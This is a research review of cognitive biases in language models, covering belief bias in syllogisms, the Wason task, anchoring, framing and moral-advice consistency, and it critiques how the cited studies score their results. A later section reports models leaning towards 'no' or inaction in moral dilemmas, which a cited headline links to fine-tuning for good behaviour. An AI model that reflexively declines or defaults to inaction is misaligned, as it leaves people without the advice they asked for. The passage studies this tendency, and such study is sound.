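The researchers' example of the effect also has problems. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, committed a fallacy about psychic powers and avoided it when the premises were reversed, but the setting had also changed, to bioengineered organisms. The problem has the same form as the one about moon 2, and the theory predicts the fallacy in either order because the same alternative matches in both. The mechanism that the theory proposes for order effects therefore did not change Gemma's answer. Claude also made the error in the order in which Gemma avoided it.

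### Believable conclusions

Richardson and colleagues used unfamiliar subject matter to stop a model's beliefs about the world from influencing its answers, but they did not exclude such beliefs completely. In the psychic setting, for example, the list of powers includes telepathy and the list of properties includes "mindreading", so a problem could include the odd premise that telepathy is not mindreading. Their design can reveal errors that come from the form of a problem. Research on content effects instead keeps the logical form fixed and varies how believable or familiar the subject is, to measure how far content shifts the answer.

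Much of this research uses syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises about categories. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give this example:

- All students read.
- Some people who read also write essays.
- Therefore some students write essays.

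Many people accept this argument, but they are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" becomes "are professors", although the form is the same. Neither version is valid, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias.

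Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to people and five language models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. People and all five models judged syllogisms more accurately when the believability of the conclusion matched its validity. The same problems also tended to be hard for both people and models, even among problems of the same type. On a much easier task, with questions such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content did not significantly affect accuracy.

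Eisape and colleagues (2024) also compared people with PaLM 2 models on syllogisms. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) summarizes such work, even the largest PaLM 2 models were sensitive to the order of the variables, which stand for the categories in the argument. This is better evidence that order can affect logical judgement than the reversal test, though it concerns the order of terms and not of whole premises. (The order of the options in a multiple-choice question is a different matter again.)

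*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten newer models, with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning. It used 1,280 syllogisms built from ten sets of related categories. The table gives one example of each kind of syllogism and the accuracy of two models on a held-out part of the syllogisms.

| Kind | Example | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, with steps | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, with steps |
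|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Valid, unbelievable | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | 68% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

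Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect by averaging two differences in accuracy. The first is how much more accurate a model is on valid arguments when the conclusion is believable than when it is unbelievable. The second is how much more accurate it is on invalid arguments when the conclusion is unbelievable than when it is believable. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, these differences were 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, giving a content effect of 34.8. With step-by-step reasoning, the effect fell to 9.6. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21.3 to 1.4.

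People mainly err by accepting invalid arguments that have believable conclusions. Qwen3-14B, when it answered directly, did well on those arguments and mostly erred by rejecting valid arguments with absurd conclusions. Both errors count towards the same content effect, so a single number can make a model look more human than it would if the two errors were counted separately.

Reasoning may not always help this much. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step answers often kept the belief bias of direct answers, with reasoning that seemed logical but ended up justifying the believable answer. The experiment limited each response to 512 tokens, which may partly explain this.

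Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a source of the effect inside the models. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations from when the model was about to answer "valid" and subtracted the average from when it was about to answer "invalid", which gave a direction representing validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, using the model's judgements of single statements. In the two main models, the two directions had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Unrelated concepts scored close to zero. Adding the truth direction to the activations could change a verdict from "invalid" to "valid", so the overlap can influence the answer. Across the ten models, those with more similar directions tended to show stronger content effects.

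### A competition to remove the effect

In early 2026, Task 11 of SemEval, a long-running series of language-processing competitions, tested how far teams could remove content effects from the judgement of syllogisms. The task had versions in English and 11 other languages. One training item has the premises "not all canines are fish" and "no fish are mammals" and the conclusion "every canine is a mammal", which is true but does not follow from them.

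At least nine teams judged every syllogism in the main English test correctly. One of them, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash replace the categories in each argument with letters, and then used a program to look up whether that form is valid. This takes most of the logical judgement away from the model. Gemini 3 Flash's unaided result is more useful for error analysis. It judged 98.4% of the arguments correctly, with a content effect of 2.13 points by SemEval's measure.

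That figure may not reflect any bias. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, point out that the measure uses absolute differences in accuracy between groups of problems. Chance differences in opposite directions therefore add up instead of cancelling. They derived the content effect to expect from a model whose errors have nothing to do with content:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*))

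Here *a* is the model's accuracy as a proportion and *N* is the number of problems in each of the four groups, about 48 of the test's 191. For an accuracy of 0.984, the formula gives about 2.0, almost exactly what Gemini 3 Flash scored. In simulations, Kartáč and colleagues found that only four submissions to this part of the competition had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased model would show.

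Even one mistake counts as a content effect. Two teams with 99.48% accuracy (190 out of 191) had a content effect of 1.06. Their combined score, which determined the ranking, was 57.68, compared with 100 for a perfect system.

Half of SemEval's measure also has little to do with content. It compares accuracy on valid and invalid arguments that are equally believable, so it reflects any general preference for one verdict. Suppose a model accepts every valid argument and 20% of invalid ones, whether or not their conclusions are believable. Its measured content effect would be 10 points, although content has no influence on its answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure would correctly give zero.

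These results don't show that content effects have disappeared. A small effect is easy to miss with 191 problems, and most teams were trying to build unbiased systems. When Kartáč and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, to judge 500 training syllogisms directly, it got 84% right and had a content effect of 14.7. Their formula gives about 3.7 for an unbiased model with that accuracy, so the errors were far from evenly spread, though part of the gap could come from a tendency to give one verdict more often.

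Kartáč and colleagues examined 21 training problems that their system had supposedly got wrong and found that 10 had incorrect labels. For example, the answer key marked this argument as invalid: every animal is flightless, every bird is an animal, so there are no birds that are not flightless. The argument is valid, even though its conclusion is absurd. Labelling errors like this are particularly harmful in a study of content effects because they penalise a system for ignoring believability.

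Muhamad and colleagues illustrate Gemini's "plausibility bias" with another doubtful case. From the premises that no bikes are cars and all bikes are vehicles, the argument concludes that some vehicles are bikes. Gemini accepted this argument, which the answer key lists as invalid. But the competition used Aristotle's logic, in which "all bikes are vehicles" implies that bikes exist, so the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. Kartáč and colleagues discuss an almost identical item about birds and explain that it fails only the formal definition of a syllogism, which requires each premise to contain a term that is missing from the conclusion. Gemini may have accepted the argument because the conclusion is true, or it may have reasoned correctly.

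### The Wason selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason designed another well-known test of content effects in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and are told that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must decide which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other.

The answer is D and 7. A D without a 3 behind it would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D behind it. The 3 is irrelevant, because the rule allows a 3 to have any letter on its other side. Most people choose the D, but many more choose the 3 than the 7.

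The task becomes much easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". People then see that they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, who correspond to D and 7.

Lampinen and colleagues found that realistic rules helped people and three of the five models they tested, with weaker evidence of a benefit for the other two. The models generally did better than the human participants, whose overall accuracy was not significantly above chance.

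Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with nine newer models. Half of their 160 problems used rules about duties, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and the other half used arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. Every model did better on the duty problems, including the four reasoning models, which are trained to reason step by step. With a plain prompt, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI reasoning model, got 100% of the duty problems and 70% of the arbitrary ones right, and Qwen3-32B got 99% and 60%.

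The study also separates two explanations for the usual mistake. Wason thought that people look for cases that confirm the rule, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A later account, matching bias, is that they pick whatever the rule mentions and overlook the word "not". Adding a "not" to the rule pulls these explanations apart. Suppose the cards show 7, an even number, D and d:

| Rule | Correct cards | Confirmation bias | Matching bias |
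|---|---|---|---|
| If odd, then uppercase | 7 and d | 7 and D | 7 and D |
| If odd, then not uppercase | 7 and D | 7 and d | 7 and D |

Matching bias leads to the right answer for the second rule. The smaller gpt-oss-20b followed this pattern on rules about duties. When neither half of the rule contained "not", it chose the confirming card 45% of the time and the card that could break the rule 55% of the time. With "not" in the second half, these figures were 5% and 95%. A model with confirmation bias would have kept choosing the confirming card.

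The pattern did not hold for the reasoning models on arbitrary rules. They chose irrelevant cards more often when the cards did *not* match the rule's wording. gpt-oss-120b chose the confirming card 5% of the time when the rule named what was on it, and 25% of the time when the rule referred to it with a "not". This looks more like difficulty with negation than matching bias.

The advantage for duties may be confounded too, because those rules both describe familiar situations and use words like "must", while the arbitrary rules do neither. An arbitrary rule with "must", such as "if a card has an odd number on one side, the other side must have an uppercase letter", would help to distinguish the effect of a duty from that of familiar content.

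## Anchoring and framing tests taken from psychology

Many tests of anchoring and framing ask for a rough estimate or a preference, so they have no correct answer of the kind a syllogism has. Researchers therefore compare answers to two matched versions of each question and count a consistent shift between them as bias. The best-known designs come from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

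In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 anchoring experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. The number seemed random, so participants had no reason to treat it as a clue.

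In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 framing experiment, participants chose how to respond to a disease that threatened 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between letting 400 people die for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Both groups faced the same options, and the gamble saves 200 people on average. But only 28% gambled when the options were described in terms of people saved, compared with 78% when they were described in terms of deaths. Either option is reasonable, but the choice should not depend on the wording.

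OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, often made the same mistakes as people. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave it 12 problems based on classic experiments. It got six right and made common human errors on the other six. It also showed a framing effect in a separate set of gambles. On the disease problem, it gambled 11.3% of the time under the "save" wording and 60% under the "die" wording, according to *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022). Small changes to Binz and Schulz's problems led to stranger errors. When told that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% green, GPT-3 put the chance that a cab was black at 20%. Binz and Schulz warned that it had probably seen many of the original problems in training. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged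 in large language models*, therefore wrote 150 new puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, the cave is half full after 59 days, not 30. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer 80% of the time, people gave it 55% of the time, and ChatGPT-4 never did. Not all models of that period made mainly human-like errors. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024), no model gave the typical human error in more than 21.7% of its responses, and most wrong answers were of other kinds.

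### Six biases in seven models

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether newer models show six human biases and whether more thinking reduces them. The study used 30 short scenarios, five for each bias, from the benchmark introduced in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Each scenario describes a manager's decision in two versions. In one of the benchmark's anchoring scenarios, a marketing manager decides how much of a budget to spend promoting a service on social media. The control version offers 11 options, from 0% to 100%. The treatment version begins with a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

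The seven models came from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. There were 65 prompts: two versions of every scenario, plus a third version of the five anchoring scenarios. Ten answers to each prompt in 19 combinations of model and thinking limit gave 12,350 calls. Kraishan scored each pair of versions as

*s* = *k* × (mean under treatment − mean under control) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of options and *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. Suppose a model's average answer is option 5 (40%) in the control version and option 7 (60%) after the question about 87%. With *k* = 1, the score is (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2. If the average had fallen to option 3 instead, the score would be −0.2.

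| Bias | Meaning | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards a number mentioned earlier | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | Choices depend on gain or loss wording | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation | Evidence for an existing belief gets more weight | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
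| Escalation of commitment | Past investment keeps a failing project going | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Things that come to mind easily seem likelier | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

The anchoring score corresponds to a shift of about 16 percentage points on a scale like the one for the marketing budget. All seven models had a positive anchoring score and a negative framing score. Only these two results remained statistically significant after a correction for testing six biases.

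All seven models answered the same five scenarios for each bias, so anything unusual about those scenarios could affect every model. The models' agreement is therefore not independent evidence, which weakens Kraishan's argument that the choice of scenarios alone would not reverse a bias in all seven.

The reversals may also come from the scoring. Without a reference number such as an anchor, the formula in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark reduces to *k* × (control answer − treatment answer), divided by the larger of the two answers. Kraishan's formula subtracts in the opposite order, yet the paper describes *k* as the benchmark's own parameter. If *k* = 1 and the control and treatment answers are 5 and 3 on a seven-point scale, the benchmark's formula gives (5 − 3)/5 = +0.4, which counts as a human-like bias, while Kraishan's gives (3 − 5)/6 = −0.33, which counts as a reversed one.

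Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction, which would require changing the sign of *k* for such items. Without that change, human-like biases would appear reversed. Anchoring could be unaffected, because the benchmark's formula can measure how far each answer is from the anchor, and the two formulas then agree when the anchor is high. A missing sign change would therefore produce roughly the published pattern, so the reversed framing effect should be checked against the study's code before anyone relies on it. The sign does not affect the study's findings about the size of the shifts.

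### More thinking as a remedy

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgement that slower deliberation can correct. If a reasoning trace works like deliberation, longer traces should reduce the shifts. Kraishan found no reliable sign of a reduction. GPT-5.1's average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.243 with thinking off and 0.299 with thinking on. Across the four families, the reasoning models' shifts were 0.031 larger, but the 95% interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, so the real difference could be zero.

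The test covers a narrower range of thinking than its design suggests. Kraishan requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but recorded how many the models actually used:

| Model | No thinking requested | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

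GPT-5.1 thought for about the same short time at every limit above zero, and the last two models had no option to turn thinking off. The results therefore provide some evidence about how a little thinking compares with none, but almost no evidence about long deliberation.

Thinking has helped more on problems whose answers can be calculated. When Hagendorff and colleagues told the late version of GPT-3 to use algebra on their puzzles, the share of tempting but wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%. The share of correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because the model also made more mistakes of other kinds.

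Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles and found a large difference between reasoning and conversational models. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal decision-maker who always takes the higher average payoff, while the conversational models' correlations were below 0.5. Training in mathematical reasoning is the likely cause, based on comparisons of related open models.

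Such training gives a model a method that works on these gambles. A 70% chance of $100 is worth $70 on average, so a model that does the multiplication will prefer it to a sure $60 however the question is worded. On the disease problem, the same calculation gives 200 people saved for both options, so it gives no reason to prefer either. In the marketing manager's budget problem, there is nothing to calculate. This may be why reasoning greatly changed Ge and colleagues' results but had little effect on Kraishan's.

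Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing, but their measure does not test framing in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. They define it as

frame consistency = 1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|

where *p* is the share of choices that go to a particular option, say the gamble. The formula rewards a model for switching options when gains become losses. That makes sense if the amounts really change sign, since a sure loss of $60 is better on average than a 70% chance of losing $100. But someone who takes the sure gain and then gambles to avoid the sure loss also switches, and gets a perfect score of 1. This is the classic human pattern. It could explain the surprising finding that people were less sensitive to framing than conversational models. The reasoning models' close match to the ideal decision-maker is better evidence that they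 lacked the human pattern on these gambles.

Changing the prompt has not been a dependable alternative to more thinking. Kraishan told models to restate every number in the question before answering, which lowered the anchoring score on all five scenarios. The average drop was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models with prompts meant to counter bias. The prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgement questions from the same benchmark.

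### Naming the experiment

Contamination is a particular concern with famous experiments. A model could reproduce a human bias because it has the bias, or because it has learned what participants in that experiment usually do. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate these explanations in 41,904 trials. Some prompts named the experiment, while others presented the same task as routine work. Each task also came in a textbook version and a version with invented content. Bose sometimes added a sentence giving the model an agreeable or disagreeable personality.

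One task came from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. A participant must say which of three lines matches another line, after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the actors about a third of the time. In Bose's version, the model read the actors' answers in a transcript. These are the results for gpt-oss-120B without an added personality:

| Measure | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
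|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | about 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Anchoring index | about 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing effect | about 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the correct answer and then wrote that it was following the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. It may have recognized the experiment and acted out the expected result, or it may have taken the word "conformity" as a hint about what to do. To distinguish these explanations, Bose suggests giving the task a wrong label, such as "anchoring", and checking whether the conformity disappears.

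Naming the experiment had almost no effect on two Llama models, which conformed less than 1% of the time under the same conditions. With the agreeable personality added, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials that named the experiment and used lines, but in only 3.8% of those that named it and used invented symbols. That drop suggests the model was drawing on what it had learned about the textbook experiment, though the symbol task was also harder for the Llama models.

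The anchoring index is usually the change in the estimate divided by the change in the anchor. In the earlier river example, raising the anchor from 200 to 5,000 kilometres raised the estimate from 700 to 2,400, so the index is 1,700/4,800, or about 0.35. An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and 1 means the estimate moves as far as the anchor. gpt-oss-120B gave the same answer to general-knowledge questions whatever the anchor, but more or less repeated the anchor when asked about invented quantities.

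Repeating the anchor may be sensible. If someone asks whether an imaginary country exports more than 500 tonnes of an imaginary mineral, 500 is the only clue to the scale. Bose gives this explanation and bias equal weight. When people know something about the answer, the anchor still pulls their estimates. The model didn't show this pattern, but it had little chance to, because no question tested partial knowledge.

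Kraishan's anchoring result has a similar weakness. A manager who hears "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" might reasonably infer that large allocations are normal. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel ruled out such inferences. In a comparable test for models, the prompt would state that the number was random.

gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings when the prompt did not name the framing experiment. When the prompt did name it, the model chose the sure option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses in the textbook version. The effect was larger with invented content, so the model was not simply recalling the published percentages. It could still have learned a general rule that people in framing experiments gamble on losses. Adding the disagreeable personality reversed the effect, to −0.32 in the textbook version. Each version had only one scenario,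 so a detail of either scenario could explain the difference between the versions.

Bose ran the anchoring and framing tests only on gpt-oss-120B. The results show that one model can produce different biases for different reasons, but not that other models share this pattern.

### Why framing results disagree

Framing effects can be large even when the prompt doesn't name the experiment. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used the disease problem and similar choices about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each in both gain and loss wording. All six models chose the safe option more often with gain wording, as people do. GPT-4.1 chose it 100% of the time for gains and 38% for losses, and Llama 4 Maverick 84% and 5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest gap, at 27 percentage points.

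The results probably differ from those of Bose's unnamed trials partly because these six models answered directly, while gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model. A fair test would give the same model the same scenarios with reasoning on and off. Recognizing the disease problem could still affect the models' answers, since all the scenarios keep its 600 units, with one-third saved.

Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four cards with details about the options. With two cards, the gap between the gain and loss wordings shrank in every model. With four, it fell to 4 points for GPT-4.1 but rose to 66 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 60 at the start. However, the cards listed more drawbacks for the gamble than for the safe option, which could narrow the gap without making the models less sensitive to wording. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time for gains, so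 the extra drawbacks could raise safe choices only for losses.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, 2026) tested framing by asking seven models whether someone should take an action such as having a treatment or making an investment. The prompt gave either the chance of success, say 60% (gain wording), or the chance of not succeeding, 40% (loss wording). The advice changed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. Usually it went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, or from "yes" to "uncertain". Direct switches between "yes" and "no" made up 0.63% of cases. GPT-5 changed its advice in 33.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22.8%, so the effect also occurs in newer models.

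Loss wording made these models more cautious, whereas in the disease problem it makes people and models gamble. Both patterns occur in people. Psychologists distinguish the framing of a risky choice, where both options are worded as gains or losses, from the framing of an attribute, where the wording makes one action sound better or worse. If a benchmark mixes the two, or assigns the wrong expected direction to one of them, models could appear to reverse the human pattern when they are behaving much as people do.

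In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7% by converting the probabilities to a standard form. This is useful, but it works largely by removing the difference in wording, so it does not show that the models became less sensitive to wording.

Some studies use "framing" even more loosely. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a vote in which people who choose option B die unless enough others choose it too. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the prompt stressed the individual's survival, and in 68.8% when it described how everyone could survive. This very large effect of wording concerns cooperation and is little evidence of how models respond to gains and losses.

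The scoring method can also determine whether a study can detect a reversal. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, reported answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases across 45 models. They marked each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, and did not measure a shift between two versions of a question. In their framing example, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another an 83% success rate, and choosing the second counts as biased. Simple arithmetic shows that the first surgeon is better, because 89% of the patients survive. A model that picked a surgeon at random would be marked biased half the time, and one that overreacted against positive wording would be marked unbiased.

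### Condemning one's own judgement

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a different inconsistency, using tasks similar to those in a 2019 study by Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji. People in the 2019 study used the fact that most surgeons and pilots are men when they estimated probabilities, but criticized someone else who did the same.

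In one task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates how likely each is to be the doctor, then learns that one of them has performed surgery and revises the estimate. Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*N*)

where *p* is the earlier probability that this person is the doctor, *D* is the share of doctors who perform surgery and *N* is the share of nurses who do. Suppose *p* is 70% for the man and 30% for the woman, *D* is 30% and *N* is 5%. After performing surgery, the man would be a doctor with a probability of 93%, and the woman with a probability of 72%.

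Both models' revised estimates were close to what the rule gives. In the main experiment, the models did a similar task about pilots and flight attendants, then read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. "Person X" said the man was more likely to be a doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's median ratings of X's fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence were 3 to 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four, and Claude's was 1. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models condemned X for the kind of reasoning they had just used.

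The models' own estimates suggest another explanation. In at least 99% of the hospital trials, they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. With *N* = 0, the formula gives a 100% chance that a person who has performed surgery is a doctor, whether that person is a man or a woman, so Person X is wrong by the models' own estimates. In a pilot study, both models always selected "equally likely" when asked about the man and the woman, which fits this explanation. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger against people, because many of them thought that some nurses perform surgery.

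Vitali and Banaji reply that the models used gender in their own estimates and then condemned X in the same session. Before the models were told about the surgery, GPT-4o's median probability that the man was the doctor was indeed 73%, and Claude's was about 67%. But it is consistent to use gender when there is no better evidence and drop it once there is. The harsh ratings are harder to explain. Claude gave X the lowest possible score for fairness every time and for intelligence 96.3% of the time, which seems excessive for a mistaken estimate. The models may have responded to a statement that sounded sexist without comparing it with their own figures. A more direct test would be to have a model rate a person who gives exactly the probabilities the model has just given for the same case.

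## Reworded questions, reordered options and where the biases come from

In an example adapted from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, someone is on an important call when a roommate needs help. "Should I leave the call?" and "Should I stay on the call?" are opposite ways of asking about the same decision, so an adviser who answers "no" to one should answer "yes" to the other. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on moral dilemmas and found that most models leaned towards "no" however the question was worded.

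### Separating "no" from inaction

People tend to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. A model with this bias would favour staying on the call, because that changes nothing, and would consistently answer "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying. A model that simply favours the word "no" would contradict itself by answering "no" to both questions.

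The table adds a second situation, in which the person is already with the roommate and the call is about to start, so helping is now the option that requires no change.

| The model favours | On the call: "Should I leave?" | On the call: "Should I stay?" | With the roommate: "Should I leave?" | With the roommate: "Should I stay?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | yes | no | no | yes |
| The call | no | yes | yes | no |
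| Inaction | no | yes | no | yes |
| Answering "no" | no | no | no | no |
| Answering "yes" | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first two columns contain all four possible pairs of answers. These pairs reveal a bias towards "yes" or "no", but a bias towards inaction produces the same pair as a judgement that the call is more important. Answers to the second situation distinguish the two.

The first experiment by Cheung and colleagues compared 285 people from a representative US sample with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. It used 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). On the group problems, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about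 half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, a difference that altruism alone can't explain.

Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, reworded the questions. The second used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

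### Inaction in 218 dilemmas

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for omission bias on a larger set of dilemmas. In one, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have them kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" each time means doing nothing in both versions, although the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second.

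| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Lee and colleagues count every pair of "no" answers as omission bias, but a model that answered at random would also produce some of these pairs, along with about as many "yes" pairs. The difference between the first two columns is therefore more informative. By that measure, the first three models lean strongly towards "no", Gemini 2.0 Flash leans towards "yes", and GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 show no clear lean towards inaction.

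In both versions, "no" means inaction. The design uses only the two "Should I leave?" questions from the earlier table, so it can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Adding the "Should I stay?" versions would solve this.

The percentages also come from unusually difficult cases. Lee and colleagues started with 657 pairs and had GPT-4.1 mini answer them as five kinds of moral philosopher. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of these roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On average, the eight models in the main test answered "no" to both versions in 30% of these pairs, compared with about 17% in a random sample of all 657.

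Asking the eight models to think step by step cut that 30% to 14%. But "yes" to both rose from 6% to 14%, so only about half of the net reduction became consistent answers. The share of "no" pairs rose to 40% when models had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, and to 57% when they had to imagine the situation with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that answers first goes on to justify its answer. That fits the averages, including the drop to 21% when a prompt asked for a moral principle before any answer. But the same prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's share from 49% to 90%.

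### The word and its place on the page

A prompt that ends "answer yes or no" puts "yes" first, so an apparent preference for "no" could be a preference for the last option. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these two preferences using 20 dilemmas, nearly all taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. The study collected 1.35 million responses from ten models, some tested at several reasoning settings.

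Each question asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, and listed either "yes" or "no" first. Huang measured how much more often a model chose a course when "yes" meant choosing it than when "no" did. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, this difference was −0.91 with "yes" listed first and about −0.48 with "no" listed first. The average, −0.70, is the bias toward the word "no". Half the gap between the two values, −0.21, is the bias toward the last option. The two biases add up when "no" is listed last and partly cancel when it is listed first.

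| Model | Reasoning | Towards "yes" (+) or "no" (−) | Towards first (+) or last (−) option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | off | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | on | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | off | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | maximum | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | off | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | low | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | off | +0.03 | −0.02 |

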